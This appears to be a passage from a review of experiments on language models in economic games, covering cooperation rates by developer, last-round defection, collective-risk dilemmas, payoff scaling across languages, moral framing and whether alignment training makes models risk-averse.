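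Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. The fixed strategies include always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

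The group games are described less clearly. In the public goods games, four players each contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, and the marginal per capita return is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. A player should therefore lose 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 on each token it gives. But Affonso also writes that the pot is multiplied by this return and then shared equally. This is probably loose wording, but if the program worked that way, each token would shrink to 0.8 or less before the four players split it, and the "cooperative" choice would make the group poorer.

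Affonso does not state the number of diners in the diner's dilemma. The cheap dish costs 5 and is worth 5, and the expensive one costs 15 and is worth 12. With *n* diners splitting the bill equally, switching to the expensive dish gains a player 7 − 10/*n*. This is positive for any group of two or more, so the expensive dish is always dominant. The number does affect how much a diner gives up by cooperating. With two diners, ordering the cheap dish leaves a player 2 worse off and saves the other diner 5. With four, it leaves the player 4.5 worse off and saves the others 7.5 in total.

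The paper also doesn't say how many players the bar game had or which choice counted as cooperative. If staying home did, the nearly empty bar in GAMA-Bench would count as almost perfect cooperation. The harvesting game has a similar problem. Players share 100 units and keep what they take, but everyone gets nothing if they take more than 70 in total. As described, the group does best by taking exactly 70, so a player who takes less than its share is being cautious rather than helping the group.

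Affonso does not report separate results for the public goods games, the diner's dilemma, the bar or the stag hunt. The supplement's contents list mentions cooperation rates "by model and game", but the table gives only one rate per model, and the spread across games appears only as a box plot. Readers therefore cannot tell from the printed numbers whether any of these models, like GPT-4 Turbo, both kept its tokens and ordered the cheap dish.

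The scope of the single rate is also uncertain. One chart labels it as the rate in the prisoner's dilemma, while a note in the supplement says it covers all ten cooperation games. The trial counts fit neither description. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate is based on 90 trials, but four prisoner's dilemmas against 13 fixed strategies, with one trial each, would produce only 52. Across all 25 models, the trials add up to 7,668, exactly the number of *ten-round* cooperation games that Affonso reports elsewhere. The rate therefore most likely covers nine games and leaves out the bar game. Affonso also doesn't explain how he decided whether a partial contribution, such as four tokens out of ten, counted as cooperation.

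### From 1.5% to 71.5%

GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
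| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Whether the most cooperative models cooperated depended heavily on what their partners did. Affonso quotes Opus 4.6 cooperating just after its partner defected, but the model did this only 4.5% of the time. Most of its defections were responses to its partner's defections.

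A model's cooperation rate therefore depends on its partners, and the two groups of models had different ones. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that also played against other models. After the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus 68%. If Haiku had played with partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did to its own, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, and the gap would have shrunk from 31 points to 17. This correction is rough because a model that cooperates more also leads partners such as tit-for-tat to cooperate more.

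GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4% of first rounds, before it had seen its partner act, and in 2.1% of rounds after its partner had cooperated, so differences between partners can't explain its low cooperation rate.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. Tit-for-tat never does either, but it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. Detecting a grudge requires observing what a model does after its partner resumes cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. GPT-4.1 also meets Affonso's thresholds for a grudge-holder, although he classifies it as a reciprocator.

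### Developers and generations

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, and its two Haiku versions were at about 39%. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash.

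Larger models are exceptions to both trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, compared with only 23.0% for GPT-5.3. Google's rate fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Affonso's "33-fold decline" at OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the decline is eightfold. He also writes that someone making that upgrade would meet a model that defects 33 times more often, but by his own figures the defection rate roughly doubles, from about 50% to 94%.

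The developer's influence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Grouping the 25 rates by developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but randomly assigning the models to seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. With so few models, the difference could be chance. Dividing the models into just two groups, the nine that met only fixed strategies and the sixteen others, accounts for 36%. Capability, choice of opponents and developer overlap too much for this design to separate their effects.

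The rates also don't carry over well to other experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the starting point of Google's rise, almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. LLaMA 3.3 70B gave nearly all its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with sanctions, but here it cooperated only 19.9% of the time. It cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). These games differed in rules and wording, and Affonso registered tests of alternative wordings but did not run them at scale. He would need such tests to support his description of the rates as "strategic personalities", because a personality should appear under more than one set of prompts.

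Older research also found differences between developers. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports on seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments that researchers at King's College London and Oxford ran, with more than 30,000 decisions in total. Google's Gemini defected more when games were likely to be short, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating. This matches the early part of Affonso's trends, when OpenAI's small models cooperated more than Google's.

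### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last, when cooperating could no longer bring a later reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped completely, and GPT-4.1 almost did. A selfish player would play the same way if it expected its partner to return cooperation.

Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, about as often as in the round before and far more often than people usually do. Many of its partners were defecting by then. If it responded to partners in round 10 as it did over the whole game, it still cooperated with more than 90% of those that had cooperated in round 9. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly, cooperating in 56.3% and 58.9% of last rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate roughly halved in the last round.

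Affonso interprets the Opus models' steadiness as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake. He notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, but acknowledges that they might not be applying backward induction to these choices. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 also ignored the last round, and suggested that it might be unable to plan ahead.

A one-round game against an anonymous partner would help decide between these interpretations, because there are no later rounds to misjudge. Affonso's 38 games include the dictator game, which is even simpler, but he doesn't report its results for individual models. In Li and Shirado's version, an earlier Claude model gave away a substantial share of its points, with or without thinking, so at least some of Claude's generosity doesn't depend on a mistake about the future.

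### Nearly everyone swerves

The models differed much less in risk-taking, which Affonso measured with two versions of chicken. In this game, two players drive towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Going straight gives the best result if the other player swerves, but if both go straight they crash. Affonso's risk-taking index is the share of rounds in which a model went straight, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. He considers this consistent with training that penalises extreme outputs, but he did not test that explanation. He had only finished products, not versions of the same model with and without that training.

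If nearly all models are equally cautious but their cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 71.5%, caution can't explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, caution should actually reduce cooperation. In Affonso's standard version, a cooperator gets 0 if the other player defects, while a defector always gets at least 1. A player who only wanted to avoid the worst outcome would swerve in chicken but defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger Claude models cooperated anyway, so something must have outweighed any such caution.

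The chicken results only partly support this argument, because swerving can also be cooperative. A player who swerves lets the other one through and spares both of them a crash. The index can't distinguish cooperation from risk aversion. It also can't show whether the models were too cautious, because the supplement doesn't give the payoffs for chicken, and if a crash is bad enough, swerving is sensible even for a player who doesn't mind risk. When nearly all models swerve nearly all the time, real differences in their risk aversion may not show up.

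The paper also doesn't name the five models that took more risks. If they were mostly the cooperative models, the link between caution and cooperation would reappear. Affonso's "risk" category also includes two other games, signalling and cheap talk, but they test how players send and interpret messages, and the index leaves them out. None of the four games offers a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with known odds, which would test risk aversion directly.

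The stag hunt would have been more useful, because caution and cooperation lead to different choices in that game. In Affonso's standard version, a player who hunts the stag gets 4 if the other player does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts the hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt the hare. A player who wants the highest average payoff should therefore hunt the stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. In the riskier version, the threshold is three-quarters.

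Affonso combines the stag hunt with other games in a coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and he takes the narrow range as a sign of shared competence. But two players who always hunt hares have a perfect coordination rate, as do two who always hunt the stag, so the rate can't be used to tell whether the models were too cautious. It also includes matching pennies, where two perfectly random players make the same choice only half the time and a higher rate doesn't mean better play.

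*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports on the stag hunt separately. Its models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families among others, mostly hunted the stag when they knew nothing about the other player. Some became warier when told how little the other player resembled them, but Claude still hunted the stag at least half the time when the stated similarity was 0%. If the models were strongly risk-averse in general, they should have chosen the hare. In the public goods game, which was the hardest for them, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates, once the stated similarity reached 60%. Claude evidently doesn't lead in every social dilemma, although it tops Affonso's ranking.

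### How firm the figures are

Affonso's paper is a single-author preprint, though he has published the data and code. The frontier models' rates are imprecise because each pairing had only one trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from 63.8% to 79.3% for Opus 4.6 and from 25.6% to 45.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is too large for this imprecision to explain, but the four leading Claude models, only 2.5 points apart, are too close to rank.

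The trial counts also conflict. Affonso reports 54,560 trials for the sixteen models that played one another and about 3,300 for the frontier models, but the first figure alone exceeds the stated total of 51,906. The counts for individual models do add up to 51,906, with 47,969 for the sixteen models and 3,937 for the frontier models. Affonso may have planned 54,560 trials for the sixteen models, but doesn't explain the missing ones and describes that group's coverage as complete.

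### Newer models

OpenAI's later models don't continue the decline. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the more successful strategies spread in simulations. With one type of prompt, 70% of the simulations with GPT-5.4 Mini ended in cooperation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 77% of the simulations that began with an uneven mix of strategies ended in aggression. The paper reports that the outcome correlated most strongly with the developer. But it tested only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI and two from Google, so the effect of the developer is hard to separate from that of the particular model.

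Sinishaw and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction in self-play. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible score of 1 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well in four types but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes. Those scores are well above the equilibrium benchmark of 0. The models were told that they were playing copies of themselves, which could encourage cooperation, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Affonso's rates.

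The strong response to partners' behaviour has held up better than the ranking of developers. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionist ones, which try to gain more than the other player. A partner's reputation had a smaller effect, with 62% cooperation when it was good and 42% when it was bad. The emotion a partner displayed had no clear effect. The three models again differed in how they played the last round.

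*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and also found that model families differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited partners. The same instruction to be "rational" shifted some families' behaviour in opposite directions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as with a copy of themselves, so their cooperation depended on the expected match in behaviour rather than the other player's identity.

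## Changing the stakes, the chance of loss and the story around the game

A risk-averse player should behave differently when a loss becomes more likely or a gamble becomes larger. Few of the games discussed so far can test this, since caution doesn't change the best choice in a single round of either social dilemma. The collective-risk dilemma is a better test because researchers can set the chance of loss from 0 to 100% without changing the other rules.

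### A shared target and a possible disaster

Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study how groups decide whether to pay to prevent dangerous climate change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave the same rules to language models. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account, and everyone then sees what the others paid. Nobody gets a payment back. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, each player keeps whatever they did not pay. If it holds less, one lottery decides for the whole group, and with probability *p* all six players lose everything they kept.

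An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays this share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise gets nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Payoff if everyone pays 20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Better plan by average payoff | Better plan with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
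| 10% | 20 | 36 | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |
| 30% | 20 | 28 | Nobody pays | Everyone pays |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | Equally good | Everyone pays |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | Everyone pays | Everyone pays |

A player who cares only about the average payoff should want the group to pay if the chance of disaster is above 50%. For a risk-averse player with square-root utility, the threshold drops to about 29%. Risk aversion therefore favours contributing in this game, whereas Huang and colleagues interpreted low contributions in GAMA-Bench as risk aversion.

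How cautious would a player have to be to pay when the chance of disaster is only 10%? Huynh and colleagues answer this for utility functions of the form *w*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where *w* is the final payoff and a larger *γ* means stronger risk aversion. The square root corresponds to *γ* = 0.5. Such a player prefers the plan in which everyone pays if

*γ* ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

When the chance of disaster is 10%, paying is justified only if *γ* is at least 0.85. Once *γ* reaches 1, ending with nothing is infinitely bad, so any chance of disaster justifies paying.

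Paying is also a gamble, because the others may not pay. If nobody else does, one player's 40 units cannot reach the target, so everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium. But risk aversion favours paying. Suppose the chance of disaster is 70%, and the other five will either all pay their shares or pay too little for the sixth player's payment to reach the target. A player who cares about the average payoff should pay if the others are at least 43% likely to pay their shares. For a risk-averse player with square-root utility, 18% is enough, because paying offers a better chance of keeping a smaller amount.

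### Payments that ignore the odds

Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each from a different company: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Grok and Qwen played without reasoning. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%.

The basic prompt calls the pool a "climate account", says the group must reach its target and mentions twice that this takes 2 units per player per round. It doesn't state what a player should try to achieve. In another version, the researchers replaced the loaded words with neutral ones and added that only its own final cash payoff matters to the player. The table shows how much of its 40 units the average player paid over the whole game.

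| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Basic prompt, 10% risk | Basic prompt, 90% risk | Cash goal, no risk | Cash goal, 10% risk | Cash goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
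| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the average payoff* | *0* | *0* | *20* | *0* | *0* | *20* |

With the basic prompt, every model except Grok contributed roughly an equal share whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 90%. Grok contributed about 6 units more at 90% than at 10%, but the difference shrank to about 2 when the researchers repeated the test.

People responded much more to the risk than the models did. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk of loss was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Groups of Claude, Gemini or Grok copies always reached it at both levels, and groups of Qwen copies never did. This measure is crude, because a group that falls just 2 units short counts as missing the target, but it still shows that people behaved differently at the two levels.

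Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes its share at any risk above zero, but not why it contributes when there is no risk. Contributing then protects no one and leaves the model poorer, yet four of the five models gave about as much as usual. Only GPT-5.6 Luna kept all its units. In GAMA-Bench, GPT-3.5 also contributed when its contributions disappeared.

Stating the cash goal removed most of these pointless payments. Claude and Gemini then paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid their full share at 10% risk. A player with *γ* of at least 0.85 would do the same, which makes this some of the better evidence for risk aversion in these experiments. But it also fits a rule of paying an equal share whenever there is any danger. A milder disaster could distinguish between the two explanations. If it took only half of a player's savings, someone who paid nothing would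 end with at least 20 units, as much as someone who paid an equal share of 20, so no amount of risk aversion would justify paying.

With the basic prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna looked extremely risk-averse. With one added paragraph about cash, it came closest of the models to weighing the odds, and paid 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Its earlier payments therefore probably came from how it interpreted the task rather than from stable risk aversion.

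Other changes to the prompt had more uneven effects. Removing the loaded words without adding a goal barely reduced payments at zero risk, though GPT-5.6 Luna was already paying almost nothing. Deleting the hints about 2 units per round didn't make any model pay less, and Qwen's payments nearly doubled to 34.7. Qwen's groups finally reached the target but ended up poorer because they paid far more than they needed to.

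Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying 2 units every round or paying nothing gave the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept paying the same amounts. A very risk-averse player could also do this, knowingly giving up some average payoff for safety. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that paying nothing gave the higher average payoff, whatever the risk.

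Qwen's last round is harder to reconcile with caution. Its copies paid 2 units in 99% of their decisions over the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. The account usually held 108 units by then, so another 2 from each player would have reached the target. They stopped even when the chance of disaster was 100%, and all ten of those groups lost everything. Nine rounds of steady payments had given each copy little reason to expect the other five to stop, which would have made its own payment useless because it could add at most 4 of the missing 12 units. The copies stopped about as often when the group needed their payments as when it didn't, so they seem to have responded to the round number rather than the danger.

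### Responding to partners but not to risk

The models did respond to other players. In another part of the study, one model joined five scripted partners who always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments. The risk level explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with the partners' behaviour. For a player that always maximised its average payoff, risk would have explained half of the variation.

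These responses were often wasteful. When the partners never paid, the model could not reach the target alone, but Qwen still paid about 30 of its 40 units, including 12 after the target had become impossible. Claude paid about 8 and Gemini 14, nearly all while success was still possible. Those early payments could be reasonable for a player that doesn't know its partners are scripted, but payments after the outcome is certain only lose money. When the partners always paid 4, Grok was the most wasteful, paying another 16 units after the group had reached the target.

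The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this may be due to poor arithmetic. But it was possible to work out the total. In self-play, Claude's copies stopped contributing in the last round 89% of the time when the account already held 120 units, and 12% of the time when it didn't.

Contributing an equal share can easily fail in mixed groups. Six Gemini copies always reached the target, but five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy did so in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen skipped its last contribution and any further shortfall made the group miss the target. Groups with Grok usually succeeded, and most of the other models took advantage of this by contributing less as the number of Grok copies grew. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok copies.

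### Larger returns, larger numbers and other languages

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers varied the return on contributing instead of the chance of loss. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, each player either contributes 10 units or keeps them. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and splits the result equally.

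| Multiplier | What a contributor loses | What the other two gain together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 | 7.33 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 19.33 |

In a single round, a selfish player should therefore keep its units, while one who cares a little about the others should contribute more as the multiplier rises. Huynh and colleagues report that, across this game and a related prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depended on the incentives, differed between languages, and declined near the end. The effect of incentives doesn't point clearly to kindness or to caution. Over ten rounds, a higher multiplier also reduces what a player loses by contributing early in the hope that others follow, so a cautious selfish player might contribute more too. The decline near the end suggests that some of the earlier cooperation depended on there being more rounds to come.

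The prisoner's dilemma in that study used three payoff sizes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten sizes, five languages and newer models. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation in which each player tries to keep its total penalty low. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the worst penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

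In standard theory, multiplying every penalty by the same number only changes the units. It also doesn't change the preferences of many risk-averse players, including those whose dislike of a penalty is a fixed power of its size. A player who becomes more cautious as the stakes grow should, if anything, cooperate less, because cooperating risks a penalty of 10 while defecting risks at most 6.

Two copies of the same model played ten rounds in each of 10,000 games. The researchers also told each copy either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The last two columns give the cooperation rate of copies told they were cooperative minus that of copies told they were selfish, in percentage points.

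| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Effect of description, no penalty above 1 | Effect of description, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

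Every model's cooperation rate changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain, but not in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative, while Qwen became slightly less so. Most of the change occurred between tiny and ordinary penalties, and raising them from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect. If risk aversion were responsible, large stakes should have mattered more. In the research that Han and colleagues review, people's responses to stakes are usually modest and tend to run in one direction within a game. Han and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment can't identify the cause.

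When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish. Qwen and Grok did this at every scale. The models may sometimes have read the penalties as rewards, an explanation that isn't among the four Han and colleagues list. The numbers form a prisoner's dilemma either way, but if higher numbers are better, the option that the researchers count as cooperation becomes the selfish choice. A model that made this mistake and acted as described would therefore appear more cooperative when the prompt called it selfish.

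The mistake is easy to make. In their 2025 paper, Huynh and colleagues describe the same numbers as payoffs in which 10 is the best result, yet they still label as defection the option that would be cooperative under that description. Misreading would not by itself explain why small numbers make the reversal more common, but it could mean that some of the measured "cooperation", especially Qwen's, was selfish play in a misunderstood game.

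In Han and colleagues' comparison of languages, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list the outcomes as penalties but tell players to maximise their reward. If models confuse penalties with rewards, the reversal should be strongest in those languages. Because of this wording, differences between the five versions also cannot be attributed to language alone.

The changes within each language are more informative, because the wording stays the same when the numbers change. In every model, the response to scaling differed between languages by a factor of about two. The response was largest in English in four of the five models, and the most cooperative language varied by model. These results rule out a single cooperation rate across languages and units, but they don't show that a model adopts the culture of the language it reads.

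### Play that stays level over the rounds

People usually contribute less as a public goods game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models do the same and interpreted the results with level-k theory. In this theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. For example, in a game where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to guess two thirds of the average choice, level 0 might guess 50, level 1 would then guess 33 and level 2 would guess 22.

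Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, and varied settings such as temperature and wording to produce 360 combinations. In the public goods game, four players each had 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In an earlier experiment with these rules, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. In the few combinations where contributions fell, they fell more slowly than in the human groups.

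Teo concludes that each model picks a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keeps it, without updating its beliefs as the game goes on. The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because four copies that each gave the average of what the others had given would also contribute the same amount for ten rounds, while responding fully to one another. Human groups usually include some people who give less than the rest, which can lead the others to give less too, but a group of copies may have no such member.

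A separate test shows that at least the largest model could respond to other players' contributions. When Teo told models how much the others contributed on average, the 32-billion-parameter model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each one-token increase in that average, similar to people who cooperate conditionally. The smallest model in this test gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. Adding a scripted free-rider to the repeated game would show whether the larger model also responds to contributions made during play.

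The 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour near the end of the game is better evidence of a fixed approach. When the prompt said which round was the last, the model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature except one. It did adjust to the type of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and continued with a stated probability than when it had a known last round. This is sensible, because a player has more to gain from cooperation when the game may go on.

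Not all models fail this way. The Gemini models in Affonso's study stopped cooperating completely in the last round, and Huynh and colleagues' Qwen3 copies stopped contributing then even though it ruined them. Stopping in the last round can also be a habit that a model follows whether or not it makes sense. Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of models, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. Its results don't particularly support risk aversion, since a cautious selfish player should have stopped contributing in a known last round.

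### When the best-paid action is wrong

The experiments above change numbers or rules, while *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) changes the story. Its test, MoralSim, places a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game in situations where the action with the highest payoff is unethical. In the first story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, rival companies decide whether to protect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to make a household cleaner safe for the environment. MoralSim also includes a neutral version without a moral story.

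In the privacy story, two companies split the new users equally if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both do, watchdogs notice, and only 60 new users sign up that month. Assuming 100 would otherwise have signed up, a company gains 25 users by violating privacy if its rival respects it, and 5 if its rival violates it too.

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. The models received no explicit goal. Each model's score is the average of the share of rounds in which it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the share of its money that it contributed in the public goods game.

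| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories, and GPT-4o's score more than tripled. The two lowest scores belong to reasoning models, though o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored in the middle. Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the players are partners in the first and competitors in the second. Misreporting earnings in the contract story also harms the other player, while violating privacy harms users outside the game, so a high score in the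 privacy story may reflect concern for users rather than willingness to cooperate with a rival.

Every model also scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Players in the public goods game can contribute part of their money, and GPT-4o's score there dropped markedly when the researchers counted only full contributions. They also suspect that the prisoner's dilemma makes the unethical action seem more acceptable by listing it as one of two options. Rephrasing the prompt had little effect, unlike with GPT-3.5 in GAMA-Bench. The moral score changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average across two set-ups with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

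Half of the games had a survival condition, which ended the simulation early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. All nine models scored lower when this condition applied. Caution would produce this result, because the unethical action pays more whatever the opponent does and so better protects the model from falling below the threshold. However, a player who weighs ethics against payoffs would also act less ethically, whatever its attitude to risk, because ethical behaviour could now make it miss all the later rounds.

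The threat also had less influence than the rest of the set-up. Backmann and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the moral scores of four language models and measured how much each feature of the game contributed to the predictions. For Claude, the survival condition accounted for about 14% of the total importance and the opponent's behaviour for 37%. For GPT-4o, the survival condition accounted for only 2%, which isn't clearly different from zero, while the contract story alone accounted for 27%.

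In the neutral version, GPT-4o kept its payoff above the threshold in every round where a wrong choice could have ended the simulation, so it was able to stay in the game. In the moral stories, it did so in only 54% of these rounds, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 52%. A player mainly concerned with avoiding losses would not have survived so much less often because of a story. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B survived 99% and 100% of these rounds in the moral stories, but they rarely chose the ethical action in any version, so their survival isn't a sign of caution either.

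## Does alignment training make models risk-averse?

Comparing models from different companies can't test well whether safety tuning causes risk aversion, because the models differ in much more than their safety tuning. A better test is to train one model further and measure its choices before and after. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) ran this test in *AI as Decision-Maker*, using gambles and investments instead of games, and concluded that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk-averse. Their numbers support this for a version trained towards all three goals. Training for harmlessness alone, which is the aim of safety tuning, had a smaller effect, and a short instruction removed that effect.

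### Measuring a model's willingness to take risks

Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. The models described themselves as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also bet part of $10, chose one of six gambles, and decided on a scale from 0 to 10 how much to put into a stock-market fund instead of government bonds.

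In the betting task, a model stakes any part *x* of its $10. It loses the stake with a probability of 67% and wins 2.5 times the stake with a probability of 33%. The average gain per dollar is 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67, or 15.5 cents, so a player who cares only about the average payoff should stake all $10. A player with square-root utility maximises

0.67 · √(10 − *x*) + 0.33 · √(10 + 2.5*x*),

which gives a stake of about $1.29. With the utility functions that Huynh and colleagues used for the collective-risk dilemma, the same calculation converts any stake into a value of *γ*, where a higher *γ* means stronger risk aversion. A stake of $5 corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.14.

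However, the prompt is ambiguous. "Win two and a half times the amount bet" could mean a payout of $2.50 for each dollar bet, including the original dollar. On that reading, a player loses 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and even a risk-neutral player should bet nothing.

The six gambles each pay one of two amounts with equal probability. The safest pays 28 either way, the second pays 24 or 36, and the riskiest pays 2 or 70. The average payoff rises to 36 by the fifth gamble and is the same for the sixth. The second gamble is best for a player with a *γ* between 1.16 and 3.46, and the fifth is best for a player with a *γ* between 0 and 0.5.

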